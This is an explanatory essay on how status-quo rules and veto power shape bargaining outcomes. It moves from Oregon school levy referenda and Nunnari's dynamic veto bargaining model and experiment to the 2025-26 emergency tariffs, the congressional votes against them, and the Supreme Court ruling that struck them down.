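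The 1971 elections give little support to that view. Voters passed 69 of the 111 budgets on the first attempt, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, 16 resubmitted the same budget, three asked for slightly more, and only ten cut it by more than 2 percent. The average proposal in these districts fell from $985 per student to $973. All 42 eventually passed a budget, so the voters conceded more than the superintendents did.

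Ladha and colleagues found no sign that superintendents learned from their defeats, though they say 42 districts may be too few to detect it. They suggest that superintendents expected a better turnout next time. In a Michigan district studied by the economist Daniel Rubinfeld, the same budget failed and then passed, mainly because more women with school-age children voted. As closure came nearer, the people with most to lose from it turned out, and some who had voted no may have changed their minds. A second vote can therefore strengthen the threat of closure.

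Banks (1990), in *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information*, considered what happens when only the proposer knows for certain what will follow a failed vote. Voters may then infer something about the fallback from the proposal, and a clever proposer will take that into account. This seems closer to a real levy campaign, in which the superintendent is usually the one who tells parents what a defeat would mean.

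Later studies suggest that the proposer's aims matter as much as the rules. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, studied 544 New York districts in the 1975–76 school year, 142 of which lost their first budget vote. Large districts behaved more like the model's superintendent, while small districts proposed budgets closer to the median voter's wishes. In the numerical example, if the fallback were 10, the voter would accept a budget of 90, but a superintendent who wanted 55 would still ask for 55. The outcome would be moderate because of the superintendent's preference.

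Stevens and Mason (1996), in *Political Markets, Property Tax Referenda, and Local School Spending*, found a similar pattern in Oregon between 1981 and 1986. They concluded that large districts used low fallbacks and implied threats of closure to get more spending than voters wanted. These districts also used state aid to replace local taxes almost dollar for dollar, which is the opposite of the 1971 result.

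### The safety net

In May 1987 Oregon voters approved a constitutional amendment, known as the safety net, that let a district whose levy failed keep raising the amount voters had last approved. The voters and school boards stayed largely the same, but in districts with low bases the fallback rose from almost nothing to the previous year's budget. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal's *The twilight of the setter* compares the years before and after the change and finds that the safety net sharply limited school boards' use of a low fallback to win approval for large budgets.

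This is the best evidence for the model because it follows a change in the fallback itself. It is weakened by the fact that voters chose the safety net and may already have been growing less willing to pay. Still, the result is what we would expect from the table when the fallback rises from 10 to 40 or 50.

Critics soon called the new rule a "safety noose". In September 1987, 37 districts with about 65,000 students were relying on it. In Hillsboro, voters rejected a $2.5 million levy, and the district cut 50 teachers and stopped paying for sports. By 1989, 48 districts were relying on the rule. Mathis describes Josephine County, which had temporarily stopped its school buses, laid off 65 employees in two years, and had no music, art or physical education teachers left.

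These cuts show why a frozen budget isn't a neutral fallback. If costs rise 4 percent a year, a frozen budget buys about 11 percent less after three years. Each year that voters refuse an increase therefore makes the fallback a little worse and restores some of the superintendent's lost power.

The safety net also made the status quo depend on earlier decisions, since this year's approved budget became next year's fallback. Gresham and Oregon City had used other funds to reduce their levies the year before, according to The Christian Science Monitor, so the safety net held them to an unusually low figure. A board that understood the rule would have reason always to ask for as much as it could get, even when it needed less.

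In 1989 the legislature asked voters to give the 100 districts without a tax base a permanent one that could grow by up to 6 percent a year. Before 1987, this might have benefited voters by Romer and Rosenthal's reasoning, but by 1989 the safety net had removed most of the threat. Voters rejected the plan by 59 percent to 41, according to Ballotpedia's *Oregon Ballot Measure 1 (May 1989)*.

The old system ended soon afterwards. In 1990 voters passed Measure 5, which limited property taxes and made the state replace the money schools lost, and in 1997 Measure 50 abolished the tax bases (Linhares, *Recent History of Oregon's Property Tax System*, 2011). Districts can still ask for local levies, but state money now pays most of their costs whether or not voters approve them. In May 2026 voters rejected five of ten school funding measures (Newsberg, *Newberg-Dundee school levy fails, district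 to move forward with cuts*, 2026). Newberg-Dundee's levy was one of the five, and the district's superintendent said that no school would close before the 2027–28 school year.

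## Committees that bargain again and again

Under Oregon's safety net, each approved budget became the fallback for the following year. In many permanent bodies, every decision becomes the fallback for the next one. Diermeier and Fong (2008), in *Legislative Bargaining with Reconsideration*, put Social Security, Medicare and similar programs at more than 60 percent of US federal spending in 2007. These programs keep paying on the terms of the last law until Congress passes another. A voter in such a body has to weigh a proposal's immediate benefits against its effect on their bargaining position in the next vote.

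In *Dynamic legislative bargaining with veto power*, Nunnari (2021) asks how much a veto is worth when each decision becomes the status quo for the next. He recalls that at the founding of the United Nations in San Francisco in June 1945, delegates from smaller countries feared that the great powers' right to block Security Council decisions would in practice also let those powers impose decisions.

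His model has three players, who divide the same fixed sum in each of infinitely many rounds. Vera holds a veto, and Ann and Ben do not. In each round, one player, chosen at random with equal probability, proposes a division. It passes if Vera and at least one of the others vote for it. If it fails, last round's division applies again. Whichever division applies becomes the status quo for the next round. The players care only about their own money, and they value a dollar next round at d dollars today, where d, their patience, is between 0 and 1. Nunnari looks for an equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by departing alone. He concentrates on strategies that depend only on the current status quo, so players don't reward or punish one another for past behavior.

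### How a right to refuse becomes a growing share

Suppose Vera has 0.40 of the money, Ann has 0.60 and Ben has nothing. If Ann proposes, she can do no better than keep the current split, because Vera would veto any share below 0.40. If Ben proposes, he offers Vera the same 0.40 and takes Ann's 0.60 for himself. If Vera proposes, she needs only one more vote, and she can win Ben's by offering him a little, because he currently has nothing. Once either Ann or Ben has nothing, Vera's share can only stay the same or rise, which Nunnari calls a ratchet effect.

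If Ben cared only about today, he would vote for any proposal. But if he is patient, he knows that by refusing he may get to propose next and take all of Ann's 0.60. Nunnari shows that Ben accepts a share equal to d/(3 − 2d) times what Ann holds.

The formula comes from comparing two values. Let H be the value to Ben of holding the 0.60, counting this round and all later ones, and let W be the value to him of starting a round with nothing while Ann holds the 0.60. With probability 1/3 Ben proposes, takes the money and gets H. Otherwise he either ends the round with nothing or gets an offer from Vera worth exactly as much to him as refusing, so in both cases his position is worth dW. Hence W = H/3 + (2/3)dW, which gives W = H/(3 − 2d). Refusing Vera today is therefore worth dW, or dH/(3 − 2d). Because the value of a holding is proportional to its size, a fraction d/(3 − 2d) of Ann's 0.60 is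 just enough to win Ben's vote.

If d is 0.5, the fraction is 0.25. Vera offers Ben 0.15, keeps 0.85 and leaves Ann with nothing. The next time Vera proposes, Ann has nothing, so she accepts a quarter of Ben's 0.15. If d is 0.9, the fraction is 0.75, and Vera has to offer much more for each vote.

| Vera's proposals so far | Vera's share, d = 0.5 | Vera's share, d = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
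| 1 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.9625 | 0.6625 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.75 |

Patience slows the ratchet but does not stop it. With d at 0.9, Vera needs nine proposals to pass 0.95, which takes about 27 rounds on average because she proposes in one round out of three.

At each step, two of the three players freely agree, and the one who sells a vote is better off that day. Ann and Ben would both gain if they could promise never to vote to ruin each other, but in this equilibrium neither can make that promise believable. When d is 0.5, their joint holding falls from 0.60 to under 0.04 in two votes, and each deal makes their own fallback worse.

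Vera will sometimes vote to cut her own share. Suppose d is 0.9 and the division is 0.40 for Vera, 0.35 for Ann and 0.25 for Ben. If Ann proposes to take Ben's money, Vera will accept as little as 0.2125, leaving Ann with 0.7875. Vera accepts because Ben then has nothing, which makes his vote cheap for her to win. Her next proposal gives him about 0.59 and herself about 0.41, slightly more than she started with. Someone who saw only the first vote might mistake it for a generous compromise by the most powerful member. In his working-paper version, *Dynamic Legislative Bargaining with Veto Power* (2018), Nunnari compares this with a committee that divides the money only once. There the veto player never supports a cut to her own share, and the starting division strongly affects the result.

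### Dividing 60 tokens in the laboratory

Nunnari tested the model on 96 undergraduates at the University of California, San Diego, between November 2012 and February 2013. Each session had 12 students in four committees of three. A student who drew the veto role kept it for the whole session, while the committees changed from one game to the next. In each round a committee divided 60 tokens, worth $2 in all. The computer drew the first status quo at random. Every member then typed a proposal, and the computer picked one of the three at random for the committee to vote on.

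To simulate patience, the experimenter rolled a die after each round to decide whether the game would continue. The chance of continuing was 0.5 in half of the sessions, which produced 320 games, and 0.75 in the other half, which produced 160. The higher chance represented more patient players.

The veto player's average share rose over the rounds in both treatments, and it was higher in the less patient committees in every round, as the theory predicts. The way it rose also matched the theory. When a veto player's proposal passed in a less patient committee, the veto player gained about 13 tokens on average, the richer of the other two members lost about 21, and the poorer gained about 8. In the more patient committees, the veto player gained only about 8 and the poorer member about 9.

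| | d = 0.5 | d = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes giving the veto player at least two-thirds | 43% | 36% |
| Chance that such an outcome survives the next round | 97% | 98% |
| Outcomes giving everyone at least a quarter | 15% | 23% |
| Chance that such an outcome survives the next round | 55% | 80% |

The last row shows the main departure from the theory. In Nunnari's equilibrium, a nearly equal split disappears in the very next round, whoever proposes. In the laboratory, most of these splits survived, especially in the patient committees. Divisions that favoured the two members without a veto also had a 67 percent chance of surviving each round in patient committees and a 29 percent chance in the others.

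That persistence matters more because the games were short. With a 0.75 chance of continuing, a game lasts four rounds on average, while a nearly equal split with an 80 percent chance of surviving each round lasts five. Many games must have ended before the shift toward the veto player had started. The experiment provides good evidence that outcomes dominated by the veto player almost never reverse, but much weaker evidence about whether a committee that began with equal shares would still have them after fifty rounds.

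Students may have kept equal splits because they thought them fair, or because Ann and Ben saw that each needed the other. The voting records count somewhat against the second explanation. In patient committees, ordinary members' support for a veto player's proposal did not detectably depend on how it affected the other ordinary member. Members who were deliberately protecting each other should have rejected proposals that ruined their partner. But this estimate averages over many kinds of status quo, so it could miss protection that occurred only in some of them. The students also could not discuss strategy openly, and Nunnari suggests allowing this in future work because discussion has changed ideas of fairness in similar experiments.

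An earlier experiment, *Veto power in committees (2010)*, looked at committees that settle a matter once. Those with a veto player took longer to decide, and the veto greatly increased the proposer's power. Calhoun believed that a veto forces compromise. In this experiment, any compromise it forced came mostly from members without a veto, who were much more willing to compromise than members with one.

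### Who may propose, and how patient the others are

Vera's share grows only in rounds when she proposes. Nunnari shows that if only Ann and Ben may propose, each will offer Vera exactly what she already has, so she stays at 0.40 forever. If she has even a small chance of proposing, her share grows again, though slowly. This suggests a simple safeguard for committee design, which is to limit veto players' power by barring them from proposing. The division would still be uneven, because whichever of Ann and Ben proposed last gets all of the other 0.60, and the other has nothing until their own turn to propose.

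Which other divisions can last depends on how patient the members are. Nunnari proves that when d is below 0.6 and all three are equally likely to propose, the only division that can be permanent in any equilibrium is the one that gives Vera everything. This is because she can always offer the poorer of the other two everything that both of them hold. Suppose everyone has a third and d is 0.5. If Ann keeps her third forever, it is worth (1/3)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.67. If she accepts two-thirds today, she gets at least 0.80, even on the worst assumptions about later rounds, so she accepts and Ben is left with nothing. At d = 0.75, keeping the third is worth 1.33 and the guaranteed value of accepting is only 0.89, so the argument no longer works.

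When d is above about 0.68, Nunnari constructs other equilibria in which shared outcomes last. Ann and Ben both refuse to leave a particular division because they expect the ratchet to start if they do. At d = 0.75, if Ann and Ben get equal shares, each must get more than 0.44, which leaves Vera less than 0.12. Nunnari's construction covers a split into exact thirds only when d exceeds roughly 0.89, so it does not explain why nearly equal splits survived so well in his experiment.

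These equilibria led him to soften his claim. In the abstract of the 2018 working paper, he wrote that policy eventually comes arbitrarily close to giving the veto player everything, however patient the players are. In the published abstract, he claimed only that there is always an equilibrium in which this happens. He still shows that it is the only lasting result if strategies never jump abruptly after a small change in the status quo and satisfy a standard consistency condition. It is unclear whether real committees meet those conditions, since people often defend a round number or a customary share and give up entirely once somebody breaches it.

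Sethi and Verriest (2025), in *Endogenous limits on veto power in dynamic bargaining*, start from the same three-player game and reach a more hopeful result. They require that an equilibrium also survive when players coordinate a change of strategy. Only one equilibrium of a standard kind meets this requirement. In that equilibrium, patient players without a veto protect each other from expropriation if they start with high shares. They report that their model fits the existing experimental data better than earlier models did. They also find that a veto player can sometimes gain by giving the other players more say over proposals, because a player without a veto who may soon propose has less reason to protect the other. Reducing the veto holder's control of the agenda is therefore a less reliable safeguard than it appears in Nunnari's extreme case, where the veto holder never proposes.

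### Members who protect each other

Diermeier and Fong give the simplest example of how players without a veto can protect each other. Three players divide six indivisible dollars, starting from a split of 1, 2 and 3. A change needs a majority, but only the first player may propose one, so nothing changes without that player's consent. If the committee voted only once, the first player would propose 4, 2 and 0, and the second would agree because they lose nothing. If the first player can propose again, the second should refuse, because the next proposal would be 6, 0 and 0, and the third player, with nothing to lose, would have no reason to oppose it. In the equilibrium Diermeier and Fong describe, the committee moves to 2, 2 and 2 and stays there. They also found equilibria in which the proposer ends up with almost everything, but these disappear if the committee must first agree to discuss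 a change.

*Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) generalises the idea to larger committees with any number of veto players. In one example, five players divide ten indivisible units, only the fifth player has a veto, and a change needs three votes. A division can last only if three of the four ordinary players hold the same amount and the fourth holds nothing. Those three can block any change, and each knows that if one of them ends up with less, that player's vote can be won with a smaller share and the others will lose out next. One lasting division gives 3 units each to three ordinary players, nothing to the fourth and 1 to the veto player. Self-interest alone limits the veto player to a tenth of the total, but it does not protect the fourth player.

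Suppose one of the three protected players now gains a veto as well. That player no longer needs the other two and stops defending them. Under the new rules a division lasts only if the three remaining ordinary players hold equal amounts, but they hold 3, 3 and 0. The committee may then move to a division in which the two veto players take everything, or to one in which they have 4 and 3 and the others have 1 each. In the second case, the player who had nothing gains a little and the other two lose most of what they had. Diermeier and colleagues prove that, in general, giving an extra player a veto upsets a lasting division unless that player held nothing.

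Requiring more votes can have the same effect. If the original committee needed four votes instead of three to make a change, the veto player and three of the other four members would have to agree, so any two of those four could block it. Two of the protected three could then secure their own shares and let the third lose everything, for instance by moving to 3, 3, 0 and 0, with 4 for the veto player.

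Diermeier and colleagues contrast these results with Tsebelis's claim that more veto players make policy more stable. His claim holds for a single decision with fixed preferences. In a committee that will meet again, what members accept now depends on what they expect later, and a new veto changes those expectations. Defenders of the sixty-vote filibuster seldom consider this possibility, although nobody has shown that it describes the Senate.

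The protection depends on units that cannot be split and on very patient players. With ten units, players must be willing to give up eleven today for twelve tomorrow, which means d above about 0.92, and finer units require still more patience. If players are less patient, as Diermeier and colleagues acknowledge, veto players can undercut the alliance by small steps and take everything in the long run. The San Diego experiment cannot distinguish between the two theories, because with 60 tokens the protective one needs d above 0.98. Assuming indivisible units seems reasonable for cabinet seats or judgeships, but less so for money.

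Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, are more pessimistic than Diermeier and Fong about a single proposer. Their agenda setter can keep making proposals, each suited to the status quo that the last vote produced. She gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the initial default, even though voters foresee what she will do and she cannot commit to later proposals. The result depends on a condition on preferences that holds when there are many possible policies, including ways of dividing money. A better fallback, like the one that helped Oregon's voters, would not protect anyone against her.

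### Several vetoes, or a veto for everyone

The same problem can arise in Nunnari's committee when several members have vetoes, a case he studied on the simplifying assumption that only veto players propose. Suppose a committee has six members. Two have vetoes and hold 0.20 each, two ordinary members hold 0.30 each, and the other two hold nothing. A change needs the votes of both veto players and two ordinary members, and d is 0.5. The veto player who proposes first offers the other 0.35, keeps 0.65 and gives the ordinary members nothing. The two who already had nothing are indifferent and, in the model, vote yes. After that, neither veto player can gain except at the other's expense, so the division stays in place, with four of the six members at zero. Requiring more ordinary votes delays this result but does not prevent it.

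When every member has a veto, however, the committee divides the whole sum immediately and never changes the division, as Anesi and Seidmann (2015) show in *Bargaining in Standing Committees with an Endogenous Default*. Each member expects the same as in a single negotiation, because nobody can later lose what they have gained. If three members start with nothing and the discount factor d is 0.9, the first proposer gets 0.40 and the others 0.30 each. At d = 0.5, the proposer gets two-thirds.

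Those results are fairly moderate, at least with patient members, but they depend on the committee starting with nothing divided. If the money has already been shared out, any change takes some from a member, who will veto it. Unanimity therefore prevents the ratchet but also preserves any initial inequality, so three members who begin with shares of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 will keep them permanently.

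Removing all the vetoes does not guarantee moderate outcomes either. When a committee votes repeatedly on a policy that lies on a line from 0 to 100, majority voting still ends at the median, a result that Anesi and Seidmann credit to David Baron, but a division of money has no such middle. In the best-known equilibrium of the majority-rule game, which Tasos Kalandrakis found, each proposer takes all the money until the next proposer takes it, so shares are equal only when averaged over a long time. Anesi and Seidmann show that patient players can also sustain many other divisions when decisions don't require unanimity, including wasteful ones that throw most of the money away.

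A veto helps stabilize policy. Anesi and Duggan (2015), in *Dynamic Bargaining and External Stability with Veto Players*, give an example of three players without vetoes who move policy from x to y to z and back to x forever. They prove that when players are patient, the list of policies is finite and at least one veto player can propose, each starting point leads to a single lasting policy. The theorem supports Tsebelis on stability, although different starting points can lead to different lasting policies.

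A status quo set by past decisions can also favour moderation. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining (2025)* models two players who repeatedly divide a sum and can each stay flexible or commit to a demand. If outside events determine the status quo, the only demand either player commits to is the whole sum, and their clashes waste part of what they could have shared. If their own past divisions determine it, there are also equilibria in which both commit to asking for half.

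## Emergency tariffs and Congress, 2025 to 2026

In those committees, nobody could create a new status quo without at least one other member's vote, but American presidents often can. Truman ended segregation in the armed forces by executive order, and Obama restricted interrogation methods the same way. Congress can normally reverse such an order only by passing a law, which the president can veto. The vetoes that make it hard for a president to pass an extreme bill therefore also make it hard for Congress to undo an extreme policy the president made alone. President Donald Trump benefited from this in 2025, when he declared national emergencies and used them to tax imports from almost every country.

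### The advantage of acting first

*Unilateral Action and Presidential Power* (Moe and Howell 1999) describes the Constitution as an incomplete contract that sets up the branches of government but leaves many of their powers vague, including the president's "executive power." Presidents want to be remembered as strong leaders, so they tend to claim powers that the text neither clearly grants nor clearly forbids. They also run the agencies that carry out policy, so they can act first and leave Congress and the courts to react.

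Moe and Howell expect Congress to react weakly. A bill to reverse the president must get through committees, both chambers and often a filibuster, and the president needs to block it at only one of these points. Members of Congress also tend to judge an order by its effect on their own voters, and few will fight for the powers of Congress. If a bill passes, the president can veto it, and Congress has overridden only about 7 percent of vetoes.

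They illustrate the argument by placing policies on a line. Suppose the average tariff can be anything from 0 to 100 and now stands at 30, which is what the majority in each chamber wants. The president wants 80. In each chamber, two-thirds of the members want 55 or less and the rest want more, so the member at 55 is the pivot for overriding a veto. Of any two tariffs, everyone prefers the one closer to what they want.

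If Congress alone could change the tariff, it would stay at 30, because no majority would vote to raise it. The table shows what happens if the president can set the tariff without Congress, which can respond only with a law that survives a veto.

| Tariff the president sets | Tariffs the pivot would accept instead | Tariff after Congress responds |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 45 to 65 | 45 |
| 55 | 55 only | 55 |
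| 65 | 45 to 65 | 45 |
| 80 | 30 to 80 | 30 |

The president's best choice is 55. Any bill to lower the tariff from there would lose the votes of the pivot and everyone who wants more than 55, so Congress could not override a veto. If the president tried to set the tariff at 80, two-thirds of Congress would support returning it to 30.

Moe and Howell emphasise that the president has to accept "a measure of moderation", and a tariff of 55 is more moderate than one of 80. But it is 25 points from what majorities in both chambers want, and they can't change it. Any tariff between 30 and 55 is equally secure once in place, so the outcome depends on who set it last.

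If simple majorities could cancel the president's action, the tariff would stay at 30. The majorities prefer 30 to every other tariff, so they would cancel any change, and the president would gain nothing by making one.

Moe and Howell warn that a model like this overstates the strength of Congress, because real members need time and effort to agree on a bill. They see control of spending as Congress's most effective power, because a president who needs new money for a plan must get Congress to act. But many unilateral actions need no new money, and tariffs raise revenue. Wiseman (2026) reports in *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall knocked down* that revenue from import taxes peaked at more than $31.4 billion in October 2025.

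### How Congress lost the power to cancel emergencies

Congress could once end a national emergency by simple majority votes. In the 1970s a Senate committee found that the United States had technically been in a state of emergency since 1933, because no president had ended the old declarations. Congress responded with the National Emergencies Act of 1976. A president could still declare an emergency alone, and so gain special powers under other laws, but the two chambers could end it by concurrent resolution, which needs only a simple majority in each and does not go to the president. In 1977 Congress put a similar check into the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president block or regulate foreign transactions to deal with an unusual threat from abroad.

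Lawyers call this kind of check a legislative veto, and the Supreme Court ruled it unconstitutional in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). An immigration judge had suspended the deportation of Jagdish Chadha, who had overstayed his student visa, because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The law allowed either chamber of Congress to overrule such decisions, and the House did so in 1975. The Court decided by 7 to 2 that an action by Congress that changes people's legal rights is legislation, so both chambers must pass it and send it to the president.

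That decision has a good deal in its favor, because one chamber, acting alone and with almost no debate, had tried to deport a man whom a judge had allowed to stay. Justice Byron White, who dissented, was more concerned about the nearly 200 other provisions that contained a legislative veto. He thought that without the veto, Congress would have to either stop delegating power or give it up permanently.

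The Court had in effect given presidents a veto over cancelling their own emergencies. In 1985 Congress rewrote the National Emergencies Act so that cancelling an emergency requires a joint resolution, which the president can veto. In the example above, adding this veto moves the tariff from 30 to 55.

In 2019, Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border after Congress refused to fund it in full. The House voted to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41, with twelve Republicans in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution. The House then voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of the two-thirds required.

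### The votes on the tariffs

On February 1, 2025, Trump declared emergencies over illegal drugs and announced tariffs on Canada, Mexico and China. On April 2 he declared another over the trade deficit and announced tariffs of at least 10 percent on almost all trading partners, with higher rates for many. No president had used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) for tariffs before, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). The rate on certain Chinese goods reached 145 percent, as the American Society of International Law notes. In August Trump raised the rate from 25 to 35 percent on Canadian goods that a regional trade agreement did not exempt, according to Bloomberg Government's *BGOV Bill Analysis* (2026).

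The announced rates, weighted by trade, averaged 32.8 percent in April 2025. They had averaged roughly 4 percent after Trump's first-term increases, according to Smith (2026), in *The gap between statutory and actual tariff rates*. The tariffs the government collected in 2025 came to less than half the announced rates.

The National Emergencies Act still gives opponents some help. Senators cannot filibuster a resolution to end an emergency, and once one chamber passes it, the other is supposed to vote within 18 calendar days, according to a letter from the office of Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat. Kaine used the procedure to force votes on the tariffs. The U.S. Senate's *S. J. Res. 77* (2025), one of the resolutions that passed, is a single sentence ending the emergency over Canada. The table shows the results of the votes and how many votes would have been needed to override a veto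 with the same turnout.

| Date | Chamber | Tariffs on | For | Against | Needed to override |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2, 2025 | Senate | Canada | 51 | 48 | 66 |
| April 30, 2025 | Senate | Most countries | 49 | 49 | 66 |
| October 28, 2025 | Senate | Brazil | 52 | 48 | 67 |
| October 29, 2025 | Senate | Canada | 50 | 46 | 64 |
| October 30, 2025 | Senate | Most countries | 51 | 47 | 66 |
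| February 11, 2026 | House | Canada | 219 | 211 | 287 |

The April 30 resolution failed on a tie because two senators who opposed the tariffs were absent. The other four Senate resolutions passed. BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that four Republicans, Susan Collins, Mitch McConnell, Lisa Murkowski and Rand Paul, voted with the Democrats on Canada in both April and October. The Washington Times (2025) described the October votes as a way to make every senator take a public position.

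The House did not vote on any of them. In March 2025 its Republican majority adopted a rule that the days that followed would not count as calendar days under the National Emergencies Act, so the 18 days never ran out. Reason's *The House Just Reclaimed Its Tariff Power From Trump* describes two more such rules, in April and September, which covered the worldwide tariffs. By early February 2026 the rules had lapsed, and Republican leaders proposed another that would have blocked votes until August. Three Republicans joined the Democrats on February 10 to defeat it. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency over Canada, with six Republicans in favour and one Democrat against.

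Fortune (2026) reported that Trump wrote that any Republican who voted against tariffs would "seriously suffer the consequences" at election time. The resolution went to the Senate Finance Committee, according to Legis1, a legislative news site. No resolution had passed both chambers when the Supreme Court ruled nine days later, so Trump had not needed to veto one.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump’s Canada Tariffs* argues that the expected veto influenced the vote because many House Republicans privately disliked the tariffs but saw no point in angering Trump over a resolution that would never become law. A month earlier, the House had failed to override his vetoes of two domestic bills. Both had passed with more than two-thirds of the vote, but many Republicans switched sides when an override would have meant defying him.

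This is a problem for the simple model, which treats the pivot's position as fixed. A pivot who wants 55 but fears losing a primary election may vote like someone who wants 80, so the president can go further than the table shows. The House rules also complicate the claim that majorities wanted to cancel the tariffs and could not. In 2025 a majority of the House voted for rules that let it avoid a vote on the tariffs, and it could have done the same under the original 1976 law. The effect of *Chadha* is clearest in February 2026. If a concurrent resolution had still been enough, the House vote and one more Senate vote like those of April and October would have ended the Canadian tariffs.

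### Should Congress have acted first?

Foster (2020) argues in *Anticipating unilateralism* that deadlock alone cannot explain why Congress leaves decisions to presidents. Presidents often announce what they will do if Congress does nothing. A member who dislikes the president's plan can't preserve the status quo by blocking a bill, because the president will then change policy anyway, so that member should want to negotiate. In 1942, for example, President Franklin Roosevelt threatened to control farm prices on his own authority, and Congress passed a law on his terms.

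Foster built a model with two presidential terms and found that the next president's power to cancel an order does not explain why members would prefer one to a law. A simplified version with the tariff numbers leaves out overrides, as Foster's basic model does. The president sets the tariff at 80 alone, then has an even chance of losing the next election to a challenger who, like the majority in Congress, wants 30 and would reset the tariff to that level. A law at 67.5 would last through both terms, because either side could block its repeal. Each player's loss is the distance between the actual tariff and the one they want, added up over both terms.

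| Player | Tariff wanted | Expected loss if presidents decide | Loss under a law at 67.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President | 80 | 0 + 25 = 25 | 12.5 + 12.5 = 25 |
| Centrist in Congress | 55 | 25 + 25 = 50 | 12.5 + 12.5 = 25 |
| Majority in Congress | 30 | 50 + 25 = 75 | 37.5 + 37.5 = 75 |

The president and the majority lose exactly as much under the law as they do when presidents decide, but the centrist loses half as much. Under presidential orders, a centrist faces a high tariff now and perhaps a low one later, whereas the law fixes a compromise. Members in the middle should therefore be the most eager to legislate.

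Foster argues that members of Congress often reject compromises because of outside pressure. Voting down a compromise can show voters, donors or activists that a member is on their side. It also leaves the decision to the president, which gives interest groups less reason to spend money for or against that member.

In 2025, House members who never had to vote on tariffs gave neither Trump nor angry importers a vote to punish. Representative Tom McClintock, a Republican who called himself a tariff skeptic, supported a rule that blocked a vote on them because he thought it unwise to change the status quo before the courts had decided.

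Foster's argument is less convincing as an account of how the tariffs began. The model assumes that Congress knows what the president can do. Trump had campaigned on tariffs, but in January 2025 nobody could be sure that a law without the word "tariff" in it would let him impose them. He also didn't offer to drop the emergencies in return for a bill. A reasonable conclusion is that members' fear of outside pressure helps explain why so few of them tried to stop the tariffs, while the president's veto explains why those who tried would probably have failed.

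### The Supreme Court ruling

Moe and Howell predicted that the courts would usually side with presidents. Presidents choose the judges and can favour candidates who take a broad view of presidential power. Judges also depend on the executive branch to carry out their rulings, which gives them a reason to avoid ruling against a president on the issues that matter most to him. But Moe and Howell considered the courts a greater threat to a president than Congress was, because nine justices can act together much more easily than 535 legislators.

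On February 20, 2026, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Court ruled 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The government had relied on a phrase that allows the president to "regulate" imports. Chief Justice John Roberts answered that regulating does not ordinarily include taxing, and that the government could not point to any law in which it did. Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett added that Congress would have had to grant so large a power explicitly. The three liberal justices in the majority thought the ordinary meaning of the text was enough to decide the case.

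Trump had appointed Gorsuch and Barrett, but that did not protect him here. One defeat does not refute a prediction about what courts usually do, and Moe and Howell did expect judges to rule against widely unpopular actions. Trump also complied with the ruling, although he criticised it.

At the hearing in November 2025, Gorsuch had raised the same problem as the numerical example. Once Congress gives the president a power, it can't take it back without the president's signature or two-thirds of each chamber. He called this a "one-way ratchet". If a court interprets a vague law in the president's favour, Congress will find that very hard to reverse. If the court interprets it narrowly, the president can still ask Congress for more power, which needs only ordinary majorities because the president will gladly sign the bill. This is a strong argument for reading emergency laws narrowly, whether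 or not one likes tariffs.

The Court's remedy came slowly, however. The U.S. Court of International Trade had ruled against the tariffs in May 2025 and an appeals court had agreed in August, but the judges suspended their rulings while the government appealed, so importers kept paying the tariffs for almost nine months after the first ruling.

The remedy was also incomplete. The government has sent refunds to importers, but in November 2026 its lawyers were still contesting an order to repay all of them, according to Law360's *CIT Can't Order Universal Tariff Refunds, Gov't Tells Fed. Circ*. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that American businesses and households bore about 90 percent of the tariffs' cost, as Almazora (2026) reports in *New Section 301 tariffs target China, EU and 12 other trade partners*. Shoppers who paid higher prices will probably get little of that money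 back.

### The replacement tariffs

Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in his dissent that the decision might do little to stop presidents from imposing tariffs, because other laws would support most of them. Trump turned to those laws at once. He used Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows a temporary tariff of up to 15 percent, to put a 10 percent tariff on imports from around the world. The Court of International Trade ruled against this tariff too, by 2 to 1 on May 7, but Craig Brightup's *Sec. 122 Tariffs Expire July 24* records that the government quickly obtained a stay, which kept the tariff in force.

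Section 122 tariffs end after 150 days unless Congress extends them. Congress did not, and on July 24, the day they expired, new tariffs took effect under Section 301 of the same act (ABC News, *What Trump's sweeping new tariffs mean for your wallet*, 2026). Section 301 lets the U.S. Trade Representative, who works for the president, tax imports from countries whose trade practices the office finds unfair. The new tariffs were 10 or 12.5 percent on imports from about 60 economies, which the administration accused of failing to keep out goods made with forced labour.

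On November 25 the Trade Representative proposed higher rates for 14 economies, this time because of their excess factory capacity. The Straits Times' *Trump wants more tariffs. How are they affecting the US economy?* (2026) lists 20 percent for China, 15 percent for the European Union and Japan, and 10 percent for Singapore, among others. The Chinese rate would be added to the roughly 25 percent tariffs from Trump's first term. The increases were still proposals on December 2, according to EconoTimes' *US trade groups back proposed tariffs on excess production* (2026), and could take effect in January 2027.

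Erica York of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, puts the average tariff rate at about 12 percent. She expects the proposed increases to bring it close to where it was before the Supreme Court's ruling, above 14 percent (Rainey 2026, *Trump Readies New Tariff Hikes for Dozens of Countries*). If she is right, the ruling will have lowered tariffs for less than a year. The justices decided only that the president had used the wrong law, not whether 14 percent was too high, so their ruling could not bring tariffs to any particular level.

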